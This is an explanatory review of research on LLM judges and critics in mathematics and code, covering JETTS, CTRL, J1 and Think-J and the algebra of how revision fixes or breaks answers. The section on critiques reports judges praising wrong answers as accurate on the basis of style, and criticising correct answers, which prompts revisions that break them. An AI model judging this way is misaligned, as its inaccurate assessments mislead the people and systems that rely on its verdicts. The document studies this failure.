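# Whether written critiques from LLM judges improve their verdicts and the answers they criticise, in mathematics and code

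## What judges, critiques and revisions are, and how their value is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that receives a question with one or more answers and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference for one answer over another, or a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". The model that wrote the answer is called the generator. Developers turned to LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended questions.

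The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) classifies judges by their inputs and outputs. A pointwise judge grades a single answer, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. The order of the two answers can sway a pairwise judge. A common remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

Judge reasoning is the text that many judges write before they give a verdict. If someone passes that text, or one drawn from it, to the generator as feedback, it becomes a critique. A critic is a model that people use or train mainly to write critiques. The main alternative to an LLM judge is a scalar reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs only a number. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it can show where a derivation went wrong, but it needs step-by-step labels for training. Liu,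 Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that written feedback is richer but usually takes longer to produce.

Developers use judges' output for reranking and refinement. In reranking, the generator samples several answers to one question and the judge picks the best. If the judge compares every pair, ten answers require 45 comparisons. An alternative that takes less compute is majority voting, which needs no judge because it samples several solutions and returns the most frequent final answer. This works well when the answer is a number, but less well for programs, since two correct programs rarely match character for character. In refinement, the generator reads a critique and revises its answer, once or repeatedly.

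Verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An LLM judge used this way is a generative reward model. Where a simple program can check the answer, developers can leave the judge out. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

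### One wrong program, four critiques

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, where the list always holds at least two distinct numbers. The generator writes this:

```
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The code sorts the list from smallest to largest and takes the second entry from the end. For [1, 4, 9] it returns 4, which is right. For [5, 5, 3] the sorted list is [3, 5, 5], so the code returns 5, but the right answer is 3. The bug shows only when the largest number occurs more than once.

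Here are four things a judge might write about it.

| Judge's response | Verdict | What the generator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect." | Right | Try something else, with no hint of what |
| "Incorrect. Handle edge cases." | Right | Guess which edge case; perhaps add a check for empty lists and leave the bug in place |
| "Incorrect. It fails on negative numbers." | Right | Repair something that works |
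| "Incorrect. [5, 5, 3] gives 5 instead of 3. Remove duplicates before sorting." | Right | Write `sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, which is correct |

The false critique can do the most harm. The original function handles negative numbers correctly, but a generator that acts on the critique might start sorting by absolute value. The function would then return 2 for [-9, 1, 2], where the original correctly returned 1, and it would still have the duplicate bug.

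All four responses earn full marks as verdicts. So a judge's text has two purposes, and it can serve one well and the other badly. The first is to improve the judge's own verdict. A judge that works through [5, 5, 3] before deciding may catch a bug that it would otherwise have passed. The test is to run the same judge with and without the reasoning and count the correct verdicts. The second purpose is to improve the generator's next answer. The test for that is to show the generator the critique, let it revise, and score the revision. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the JETTS benchmark, which scores judges both on picking answers and on writing critiques.

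Judging critiques by their verdicts takes much less work than running revisions, but it can misjudge their quality. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check this method on CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that rates a critique as good whenever its verdict is right. The verdict was right for 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with low quality, which is nearly a third of those the benchmark would have passed. Another 14.6% were good critiques with a wrong verdict. These figures imply that 68% of the critiques with a right verdict were good, against 78% of those with a wrong one. That gap is too little to base a theory on, but it is hard to reconcile with using verdicts to measure critiques.

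Tang and colleagues' remedy is to score a critique by whether the correction that follows is right. They acknowledge that a capable model can ignore the flawed answer and solve the problem afresh, in which case the critique gets credit it doesn't deserve. They tuned their prompts and added a check to discourage this. In their benchmark, the same model writes the critique and the correction, so a good score is only indirect evidence that the critique would help a different generator.

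The two jobs overlap in many refinement loops, where the verdict decides whether the generator revises at all. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the loop stops as soon as the critic labels the answer correct. A wrong verdict can therefore leave a bug in place or make the generator revise a program that already works.

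### Why mathematics and code

These counts require knowing which answers are right. For an essay, that means asking people, who may disagree. In mathematics and code, a computer can often check the answer by comparing the final number with an answer key, running the program on a set of tests, or verifying every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean. The same check then scores both the judge's verdict, by whether it agrees with the check's result, and the generator's revision, by whether it passes.

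The checks can miss errors, though, and this distorts the measurement of judges in particular. Suppose the test suite for the second-largest function contains only [1, 4, 9] and [2, 7, 3]. The buggy program passes both tests, so a judge that correctly answers "incorrect" is marked wrong, and a revision that fixes the bug earns no credit. Real test suites also miss bugs. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthened the tests in a software-repair benchmark, found that 19.78% of the patches previously labelled "solved" were wrong. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, reports that all models' scores fell as the number of test cases grew.

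In mathematics, an answer key checks only the final answer, so a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still pass. A proof checker is far stricter, but as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, and most of the defects arise in translating the problem into the formal statement. Proofs in ordinary prose can't be checked mechanically unless someone formalizes them first, and LLM judges are an unreliable substitute. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared LLM judges with human experts on university-level proofs and found the LLMs too lenient. In one example, the argument required a graph to be connected, but the proof never assumed this. The human expert gave proofs with this gap 0.5 out of 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9.

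Even a perfect check measures only part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. This is mostly an advantage for the two questions here, because answering them requires counting right and wrong verdicts and answers.

### The arithmetic of revision

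Xie and colleagues, in the same paper that introduced their trained critic CTRL, describe repeated revision with three numbers. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the revision. Let c be the chance that a right answer stays right, and w the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. After one round, the share of right answers is

p′ = p·c + (1 − p)·w

The first term counts the right answers that survived and the second counts the wrong ones that the generator fixed. Subtract p from both sides to get the change:

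p′ − p = (1 − p)·w − p·(1 − c)

So revision raises accuracy only if the generator fixes more answers than it breaks, that is, if (1 − p)·w > p·(1 − c). Here w is the wrong-to-right rate and 1 − c is the right-to-wrong rate.

In a simulation, Xie and colleagues use c = 0.9 and w = 0.3 for a strong critic. If a generator gets 10 of 100 programs right, revision with this critic fixes 27 of the 90 wrong programs and breaks 1 of the 10 right ones, so the score rises from 10 to 36. If the generator gets 80 right, revision with the same critic fixes 6 of the 20 wrong programs and breaks 8 of the 80 right ones, so the score falls from 80 to 78.

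*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states the break-even condition in terms of p, the generator's accuracy before revision. Revision raises accuracy only if the wrong-to-right rate exceeds the right-to-wrong rate multiplied by p/(1 − p). The multiplier is 3 for a generator that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, if revision breaks more than one in 19 right answers, accuracy falls even if it fixes every wrong answer.

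Whether revision raises accuracy depends partly on how many answers were right to begin with. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B initially got only 17.4% right. It overturned 19.1% of its right answers and fixed 35% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 right answers. It overturned 31 of them (2.5%) and fixed 27 of its 99 wrong ones (27%), ending with 4 fewer right answers. A length limit cut off about half of its initial reasoning traces, so this result is about truncated reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 10 of the 28 GSM8K settings.

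Accuracy before and after revision is therefore not enough to tell how good a critique was. Reitich shows this with a published result in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 could have fixed none of its wrong answers and broken 8 right ones, or fixed all 9 wrong answers and broken 17 right ones. Telling these cases apart requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after revision.

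What happens if the generator keeps revising? If c and w stay the same in every round, the share of right answers settles at the level where repairs and breakages cancel. Call that level L, set L = L·c + (1 − L)·w, and solve:

L = w / (1 − c + w)

For c = 0.9 and w = 0.3 this gives 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Each round multiplies the distance to that level by c − w, here 0.6. The generator that starts at 10% rises to 36%, then 52%, then 61%, approaching 75%. The one that starts at 80% falls towards the same level. For Xie and colleagues' weak critic, with c = 0.7 and w = 0.15, the level is one third. Their simulation starts at 10%, where even the weak critic raises accuracy. A generator that already gets half its answers right would lose accuracy from the first round.

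The ceiling disappears only if revision never turns a right answer wrong. In that case c = 1, and the formula gives L = 1 for any w above zero, so enough rounds will eventually fix every wrong answer. A perfect checker has this effect when it halts the loop at the first right answer. Undisclosed use of the answer key to decide when to stop produces flattering curves in experiments for the same reason.

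The formula assumes that c and w stay constant from round to round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it over five rounds of revision. For Llama3-8B, both rates barely changed. When the researchers artificially set the initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, it converged on the same final value. This is decent support for the limit, but the models revised after simply being asked the question again, without a critique. The results could well differ with a critic that repeats or reverses its earlier criticisms.

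The comparison of the 10% generator with the 80% generator assumes that the rates are constant across generators as well as over rounds. Reitich's experiments suggest that this assumption often fails. On 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich gave one model a worked solution by another and had it solve the problem again. With Mistral's solutions in view, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and abandoned 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and abandoned 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The text that the model sees also affects the rates. When Reitich had a model revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them; with extra material from another model in the prompt, it broke 100. The rates therefore depend on the critic, generator,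 prompt and set of problems together, and can't be determined from the critic alone.

Xie and colleagues report a real case of one critic with two generators. The critic is Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, before any special training, and the problems come from CodeContests, a collection of hard competition tasks. When it criticised its own programs, the share that passed rose from 7.88% to 8.36%. When it criticised programs by the stronger GPT-4o, the share fell from 20.61% to 20.24%. The paper reports repairs and breakages as shares of all problems. Converted into rates, 2.5% of wrong programs became right and 23% of right ones became wrong with Qwen2.5-Coder as generator, compared with 4.4% and 19% with GPT-4o. Both rates were better with GPT-4o, but the overall result was worse because more of its programs were right to begin with and could be broken. The changes in the share that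 passed are small enough to be noise. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, the same critic raised GPT-4o's share from 32.32% to 35.36%, because fewer than 3% of its right programs became wrong.

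## The view that current judge reasoning helps neither judges nor generators

Xie and colleagues' untrained critic barely changed the share of programs that passed on the harder problem set. In April 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported similarly disappointing results from a much larger study, which tested ten LLM judges on JETTS. They concluded that the judges' written reasoning doesn't improve their verdicts, especially in mathematics and code, and is of little use to generators as critique.

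There were decent reasons to expect judges' reasoning to help. Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, helps language models solve mathematics problems, so it could plausibly help them mark other models' solutions. A critique can also describe a mistake, while a scalar reward model gives only a number. If these descriptions are useless in practice, LLM judges lose much of their appeal over reward models.

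### How JETTS scores a judge

The ten judges range from 7 billion (7B) to 70B parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, and the eight generators range from 6.7B to 72B. Three of the eight datasets test mathematics: GSM8K, CHAMP, which has 270 competition-level problems, and the hardest level of a competition set called MATH. Three test code: HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which ask for short Python functions, and BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks involve more varied function calls and more complex instructions. The last two test instruction following and are relevant here only because some of the averages include them.

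Each judge performs up to three tasks: reranking ten finished answers, refinement, and step-level beam search, in which it chooses among partial answers while the generator is still writing.

The baseline for all three is the generator's greedy answer, which it produces by taking the most probable next token every time. Keeping that answer requires no judge at all. For reranking and beam search, Zhou and colleagues define a judge's normalized helpfulness as

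h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

where each term is a share of problems solved, and the oracle is an imaginary perfect judge that picks a right answer whenever there is one. Suppose the greedy answers are right on 60 of 100 problems, and at least one of the ten answers is right on 80. If the judge's picks are right on 66, then h = (66 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.3. The judge has captured 30% of the available gain.

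A score of zero on this scale is better than chance. Random choice averaged −0.193 in reranking, because the nine other answers are sampled with some randomness and tend to be worse than the greedy one. A judge that scores zero can therefore tell good answers from bad to some extent, but the user would do just as well by keeping the greedy answer.

Refinement has no such ceiling, since a revision can be better than any of the original ten answers. It is measured by the effective improvement ratio, the smaller of refinement/reranking and refinement/greedy. If refinement solves 63 problems in the example above, the ratios are 63/66 = 0.955 and 63/60 = 1.05, so the effective ratio is 0.955. Revising with the judge's critiques would solve three more problems than greedy decoding, while using the judge to pick from separate answers would solve six more.

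A judge can get a better refinement score on this measure by becoming worse at reranking, even if its critiques are no better. If its picks solved only 60 problems while refinement still solved 63, both ratios would be 1.05.

### Picking one of ten finished answers

Most of the judges rerank the ten answers to each problem by comparing every pair in both orders, which takes 90 judgments. Some can also score each answer alone from 1 to 5, which takes far fewer judgments but usually worked worse. The judges were too lenient when scoring this way. They often gave top marks to a large fraction of the answers, and the most lenient gave all ten the same high score.

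| Judge | Writes reasoning | Reranking (h) | Beam search (h) | Refinement (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 7B | Yes | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | Yes | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | No | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| OffsetBias 8B | No | −0.020 | 0.015 | – |
| Themis 8B | Yes | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | Yes | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.943 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | Yes | −0.079 | −0.083 | 0.966 |
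| SFR-Judge 70B | Yes | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | No | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | Yes | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Best scalar reward model | No | 0.113 | – | – |
| Process reward model, 7B | No | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | – | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Judges did worst on code. Zhou and colleagues fitted a line to helpfulness against the ratio of judge size to generator size, and for code the line stays below zero throughout. It slightly underestimates the largest judges. The published code results average 0.146 for Skywork-Critic 70B, 0.042 for SFR-Judge 70B and 0.029 for Self-Taught Evaluator 70B. The six smaller judges that compare pairs all average below zero. The two Prometheus judges, at −0.379 and −0.299, do worse than random choice, which averages −0.165 on code.

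These averages can depend heavily on a few problems, though. On HumanEval+, the greedy programs of the generator Qwen2.5-Coder 7B pass on 142 of the 164 problems, and a perfect judge could reach 154. With only 12 problems to gain, each one moves h by 0.083. SFR-Judge 70B ended up four problems below greedy, for an h of −0.334, and Prometheus-2 7B ended up 19 below, for −1.585. This pairing of generator and benchmark counts as much in the average as a pairing on all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. Still, all nine judges that compared pairs of programs fell below greedy here, so the direction of the result isn't in doubt.

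In mathematics, larger judges do help. Helpfulness rises with the judge's size relative to the generator's, a statistically significant trend. When the judge is about a tenth of the generator's size, helpfulness is negative on average, though there are exceptions. For example, SFR-Judge 8B raised Llama 70B's score on MATH from 43.8% to 48.1%, but a majority vote over the same ten answers scored 52.5%.

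Nearly all the judges struggle to beat majority voting. On GSM8K, only SFR-Judge 70B and Skywork-Critic 70B beat it by a substantial margin, and only with fairly weak generators. On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B did so, with small and medium generators. Its best case there was with Llama 8B, where the greedy answers were right 24.7% of the time, the majority vote 33.1% and the judge's picks 36.7%. A perfect judge would have reached 53.5%, so even the best judge missed most of the possible gain.

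Models that had done well on earlier judge benchmarks did poorly on JETTS. On RewardBench, a popular test of reward models and judges, Skywork-Critic 8B trails its 70B sibling by only about 4 percentage points. On JETTS reranking, the 8B model scores 0.039 and the 70B model 0.177. RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so a judge can often find the better one by its style or formatting. In JETTS, all ten answers come from the same generator and look much alike. Zhou and colleagues think this difference contributes to the gap, which seems right and fits what they later saw in the critiques.

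### Picking while the answer is still unfinished

In beam search, a step is one line of the answer. The generator writes ten versions of the first line and the judge keeps the best five. The generator then writes two versions of the next line for each, which gives ten candidates again. This repeats until the answers are complete or reach a limit of ten steps, and the judge then picks one.

Here a process reward model with only 7B parameters scored 0.195 overall, against 0.138 for the best judge. Its advantage was largest in mathematics, the subject its developers trained it on. It raised Llama 8B's accuracy on MATH from 23.9% to 42.6%, while SFR-Judge 70B raised it to 34.1%. On code, Skywork-Critic 70B was the only judge with a statistically significant improvement, and the process reward model did respectably despite its training in mathematics.

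It isn't safe to compare these helpfulness scores with the reranking ones. SFR-Judge 70B raised Llama 8B's accuracy on MATH by about 10 points in beam search and 12 in reranking, yet its h was 0.148 in beam search and 0.417 in reranking. The difference comes from the oracle, whose accuracy was 93.3% in beam search and 53.5% in reranking. A search tree for a mathematics problem contained 945 finished answers on average, and with that many attempts some will reach the right number by bad reasoning. These count as correct for the oracle. Comparisons between judges within beam search don't have this problem.

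The judges may have done poorly because nobody had trained them to assess partial answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having the generator finish each partial answer before the judge saw it. In mathematics this helped seven of the ten judges, some by a factor of two or three, but it also helped the process reward model. On code it helped five judges and hurt five. Unfamiliar input therefore explains part of the judges' weakness in mathematics but none of their deficit against the process reward model, at least for SFR-Judge 70B and Llama 8B on MATH. With finished answers, the judge reached 0.239 there and the reward model reached 0.356.

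### What the written reasoning adds to the verdict

This evidence shows that the judges' verdicts were often poor, but it doesn't yet show that their reasoning was to blame or that it failed to help. The verdicts might have been even worse without the reasoning.

The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two judges that both started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Skywork-Critic 70B, which writes no critique despite its name, has an overall reranking score of 0.177. SFR-Judge 70B, which writes its reasoning before the verdict, scores 0.171. Self-Taught Evaluator 70B, which started from the same model and also writes reasoning, scores 0.095. On these totals, writing out reasoning does not appear to improve reranking.

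The near tie disappears when the results are split up by dataset. These are averages over six generators:

| Dataset | SFR-Judge 70B (writes reasoning) | Skywork-Critic 70B (writes none) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.357 |
| MATH | 0.351 | 0.192 | 0.292 |
| CHAMP | 0.051 | 0.051 | – |
| HumanEval+ | 0.112 | 0.170 | – |
| MBPP+ | −0.061 | 0.182 | – |
| BigCodeBench | 0.076 | 0.085 | – |

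The judge that writes reasoning is far ahead on MATH, where it is also the only one of the two to beat majority voting on average, but it is far behind on MBPP+. It leads 0.253 to 0.199 over the three mathematics sets together and trails 0.042 to 0.146 over the three code sets. The 8B versions of the two judges, which also share a starting model, show the same pattern, with SFR-Judge 8B leading 0.134 to 0.080 in mathematics and trailing −0.121 to −0.021 on code.

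The two families differ in training as well as in whether they write reasoning, so their results don't establish that reasoning helps judges in mathematics and hurts them on code. SFR-Judge's developers trained it on examples from many sources with direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. Skywork-Critic's developers used ordinary supervised training on a smaller, curated set. Either the data or the training method could produce the split between mathematics and code. Because of that split, the tie at 0.17 or 0.18 can't be read as evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

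Zhou and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is insufficient for better judgments because judges that reason gave weak verdicts. This evidence is indirect, since they never ran the same judge with and without its reasoning.

Two of their side experiments bear on the question but don't answer it. In one, they gave Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained as a judge, the same prompt as SFR-Judge. Specialized judges of about the same size beat it clearly on instruction following and moderately in mathematics, but did worse on code. Training had apparently made them better at judging instruction following, sometimes at the expense of other abilities. In the other experiment, they told SFR-Judge 8B to put correctness and sound logic first when comparing mathematics solutions, and correct functionality first when comparing programs. The instructions didn't improve its verdicts.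 Its scores fell on every dataset, though none of the drops was statistically significant.

The view has some more direct support outside mathematics and code. Bavaresco (2025) compared LLM judges with human annotators on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of over 70,000 items, and found that chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably improve the judges' agreement with the annotators. This is only weak evidence about mathematics and code, because the human judgments cover qualities such as fluency, where step-by-step working helps less than it does in checking a proof or a program.

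### Revising after a critique

The evidence on critiques is more direct, because here the generators read them. Six judges could both score a single answer and critique it, and each gave feedback to four generators. The generator saw the score and critique, then either revised its answer or replied that the answer needed no revision. After at most nine revisions, the judge chose the best of all the versions, including the original.

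The judges' effective ratios were all below 1, ranging from 0.941 for SFR-Judge 8B to 0.996 for Themis. Instruction following lowered these averages the most, but SFR-Judge 70B's ratio was also below 1 in mathematics (0.961) and code (0.981). Refinement, averaged over the judges, did not meaningfully beat both the greedy answer and reranking on any dataset.

Three of the four generators seldom revised their answers for many rounds. The fourth, Llama 8B, tended either to stop almost at once or to use all nine rounds. Even then, the judge usually chose an early version at the end, and the original answer was its most common choice.

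Critiques from SFR-Judge 8B did not change Qwen 32B's accuracy on MATH. The generator started with 756 right answers and 568 wrong ones. Its accuracy was the same for the original answer, the last revision, a random version and the best version that a perfect judge could have chosen. So none of the wrong answers became right in any round, and none of the right ones became wrong.

In other cases, critiques made the answers worse. With SFR-Judge 8B as critic, all four generators lost between 5.8 and 8.2 points on MBPP+, even after the judge had picked the version it preferred. For Llama 8B, the published percentages can be converted to approximate counts. Of 378 programs, 206 passed at the start and 170 after the last revision. At least one version passed on 224 problems, so revision fixed 18 of the 172 wrong programs at some point. Some of those fixes may not have lasted, so between 36 and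 54 of the 206 right programs were broken by the end. The right-to-wrong rate was therefore 17% to 26%, and the wrong-to-right rate was at most 10%. At these rates, revision would lower accuracy for any generator that starts above about 37%, and Llama 8B started at 54.5%.

But the effective ratio also hides some success. SFR-Judge 70B has one of the lower ratios, 0.951, and yet its critiques went along with better answers from Llama 8B on all six mathematics and code datasets. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

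| Dataset | Greedy answer | Last revision | Judge's pick among the revisions and the original | Judge's pick among ten separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.7 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 93.7 |
| MATH | 24.7 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 36.7 |
| CHAMP | 29.3 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 34.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 63.4 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| MBPP+ | 54.5 | 56.1 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| BigCodeBench | 31.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 |

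The last revision beats the greedy answer on every dataset, even before the judge picks among the revisions. The ratio is low because the same judge gained more on four of the six datasets by choosing among separate answers, as the final column shows. Themis ranked highest for refinement, at 0.996, because it mostly left answers unchanged and was a poor reranker, so its refinement score was compared with a low reranking score. A ratio below 1 means that refinement was a worse use of the judge than reranking, which is an important practical finding, but it doesn't mean that the critiques were worthless.

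It is unclear how much the critiques contributed to these gains. Llama 8B was also the weakest of the four generators, and its judge was almost nine times its size. With the same judge, the three larger generators' accuracy after refinement was between 97% and 103% of their greedy accuracy. JETTS also has no condition in which the generator revises without reading a critique, and Zhang's experiments show that such revision alone can sometimes improve Llama-3.1-8B's results considerably. The comparison with greedy answers does not show whether critiques help more than using the same amount of computation for further attempts.

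### Praise for clear writing, complaints about length

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 refinements to find out why the critiques helped so little. They describe two main failures but don't say how often either occurred. Judges praised wrong answers for their style, so the generator had no reason to change them. Judges also criticised the style of right answers, which led to pointless revisions that could make those answers wrong.

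Their example of undeserved praise is a counting problem. A 5×5 grid has a black square at its centre, and the question is how many squares of any size, from 1×1 to 5×5, contain it. Qwen 72B counted 1, 4, 4, 4 and 1 for the five sizes in order, for a total of 14. But the grid has nine 3×3 squares and all of them contain the centre, so the middle number should be 9 and the total 19. The critique by SFR-Judge 70B called the explanation concise and easy to follow, and stated that the counts were accurate. Refinement stopped there, so the error was not corrected.

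The judge could have caught this mistake by recounting a single size, but nothing in its critique suggests that it did. The critique reads like a general description of a good solution and would fit almost any tidy answer to the same question.

In the opposite example, Llama 8B correctly solved a trigonometry problem whose answer is −24/25. SFR-Judge 70B agreed that the solution was accurate but complained that it had more steps than necessary, and the generator kept revising over six rounds. The critique did not mention a more substantive mistake, and said that the solution had applied the mathematics correctly. The problem involves two angles that add up to 180°, so the solution needs the rule for cos(180° − θ), but Llama 8B cited the rule for cos(θ + 180°). Both equal −cos θ, so the mistake did not affect the answer.

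These examples fit the numbers, but they can't show how common the failures are, because researchers picked them as illustrations. Judges' leniency towards wrong answers would explain why so many of those answers were never revised, and their complaints about style would explain why revision broke some correct programs.

The judges' instructions may be partly responsible. The standard prompt for SFR-Judge listed how precisely an answer follows the instruction as the first criterion, followed by helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. Both critiques closely echo this list, and one even praises the trigonometry solution for being harmless. A prompt to check every step might have produced different critiques. The researchers did use prompts about correctness, but to rerank answers with the 8B judge and not to write critiques for revision, so those results don't settle the question.

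### Which judges the result covers

JETTS provides strong evidence about one generation of models. All ten judges came out in 2024, and their supervised or preference training focused heavily on following instructions. None had the reasoning training that later judges received, which rewards a model for reaching correct verdicts after working through a problem at length. If the judges failed because they barely checked the answers, such training is an obvious thing to try.

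The critiques have a similar limitation. The judges' training rewarded text that accompanied a good verdict, whether or not a generator could use that text to fix anything. Critics such as Xie and colleagues' CTRL are trained in a way that does depend on the revision, so the results for SFR-Judge or Prometheus don't predict how they will do.

Zhou and colleagues limit the claim to current judges. As a next step, they propose getting judges to "produce better and more useful reasoning", so they presumably think written reasoning can help. They also want judges to score single answers better, which would reduce the compute needed for reranking.

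## The view that reasoning before the verdict makes better judges

Seven of the ten judges in JETTS wrote out reasoning, but none of them had been trained to work through a problem at length before deciding. A rival view is that reasoning improves verdicts, provided the judge uses it to check the answer.

On this view, checking a proof requires following its steps, and checking a program requires tracing it on some input. A judge that writes before giving its verdict can trace `sorted(nums)[-2]` on [5, 5, 3] line by line, using each line to work out the next, while a judge that answers at once has to spot the bug caused by duplicates in a single step.

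The idea predates JETTS. In August 2024, Lunjun Zhang and colleagues proposed generative verifiers, language models that assess a solution by producing text. Later, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long, self-correcting solutions through reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. The same method can train a judge, given pairs of answers in which the better one is known.

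### How J1 learns to judge

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges this way, starting from Llama models with 8B and 70B parameters. They used 22,000 pairs of answers that needed no human labels. For 5,000 problems from MATH, the worse answer was a model's solution with a wrong final result. The other 17,000 pairs started from real user requests to a chatbot. For the worse answer, a model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that version, which gives a decent answer to the wrong question.

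During training, the judge reads a request and two answers, writes its reasoning and names the better answer. It makes five attempts at each pair. An attempt scores 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training algorithm compares each score with the average for the five. If two of the five are right, the average is 0.4, so training makes the text of those two more likely and the text of the other three less likely. Only the verdict is scored, so the reasoning changes only because some ways of reasoning lead to right verdicts more often than others.

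To make the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. In a stricter variant, the judge earns the reward only if it is right in both orders. For the 8B judge, the stricter reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, where random guessing would give 25%. The share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order dropped from 59.2% to 58.4%. The paper's main results come from the version without the stricter reward.

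The table shows how often several judges picked the right answer over a wrong one in Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that includes pairs from MATH and MBPP+. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Type | MATH | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Untrained as a judge | 62.9 | 50.1 |
| J1 8B | Reasoning rewarded | 70.0 | 53.1 |
| Llama 70B | Untrained as a judge | 73.1 | 59.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | Same pairs as J1, preference optimization | 81.7 | 62.2 |
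| J1 70B | Reasoning rewarded | 86.0 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B | Scalar reward model | 73.2 | 68.8 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Scalar reward model | 46.2 | 69.1 |

The 70B judge gained 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 on code, where two much smaller scalar reward models still beat it. The training pairs included thousands of mathematics problems but no comparable set of programs, which may explain the weaker result on code. A pointwise version of J1 70B did far better on MBPP+, but only with much more computation. It scored 60.7% when it gave each answer one score and 81.9% when it averaged 32 scores per answer, partly because averages tie less often.

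Long reasoning doesn't always make a model a better judge without training in judging. DeepSeek trained a Llama 70B model to imitate R1's reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs of answers (unrelated to Bavaresco's JUDGE-BENCH), this model picked the better answer in both orders 46.0% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary Llama 70B at 48.6%. J1 70B, which was trained to judge, reached 60.0%, and R1, which is almost ten times larger, reached 68.9%.

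All this shows that the training works, but not how much of the gain comes from the reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues varied the prompt, the reward and the format of the verdict, and most of these changes made little difference. They didn't compare J1 with the same model trained on the same pairs, with the same rewards, to give only a verdict, so some of J1's gain could come from practice at choosing between answers.

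### Bare verdicts, short reasons and long ones

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, came closer to that comparison. They trained two small models in several ways on two sets of preference pairs, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF. These are the resulting accuracies on the mathematics and code section of RewardBench:

| Starting model and pairs | Imitates bare verdicts | Imitates reasoning and verdicts | Think-J (reinforcement learning) | Scalar classifier |
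|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 47.8 | 62.6 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, HH-RLHF | 69.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | 61.3 | 64.7 | 79.8 | 76.9 |

Imitating good reasoning helps a lot in the first row, hurts in the second and makes little difference in the other two. Think-J beats both kinds of imitation in all four rows, but no column uses reinforcement learning on bare verdicts. As with J1, the gain may therefore come from the reinforcement learning rather than the reasoning. The scalar classifier does much better than Think-J with Llama but worse with Qwen, so it is hard to predict from these four rows which method would win with a third model.

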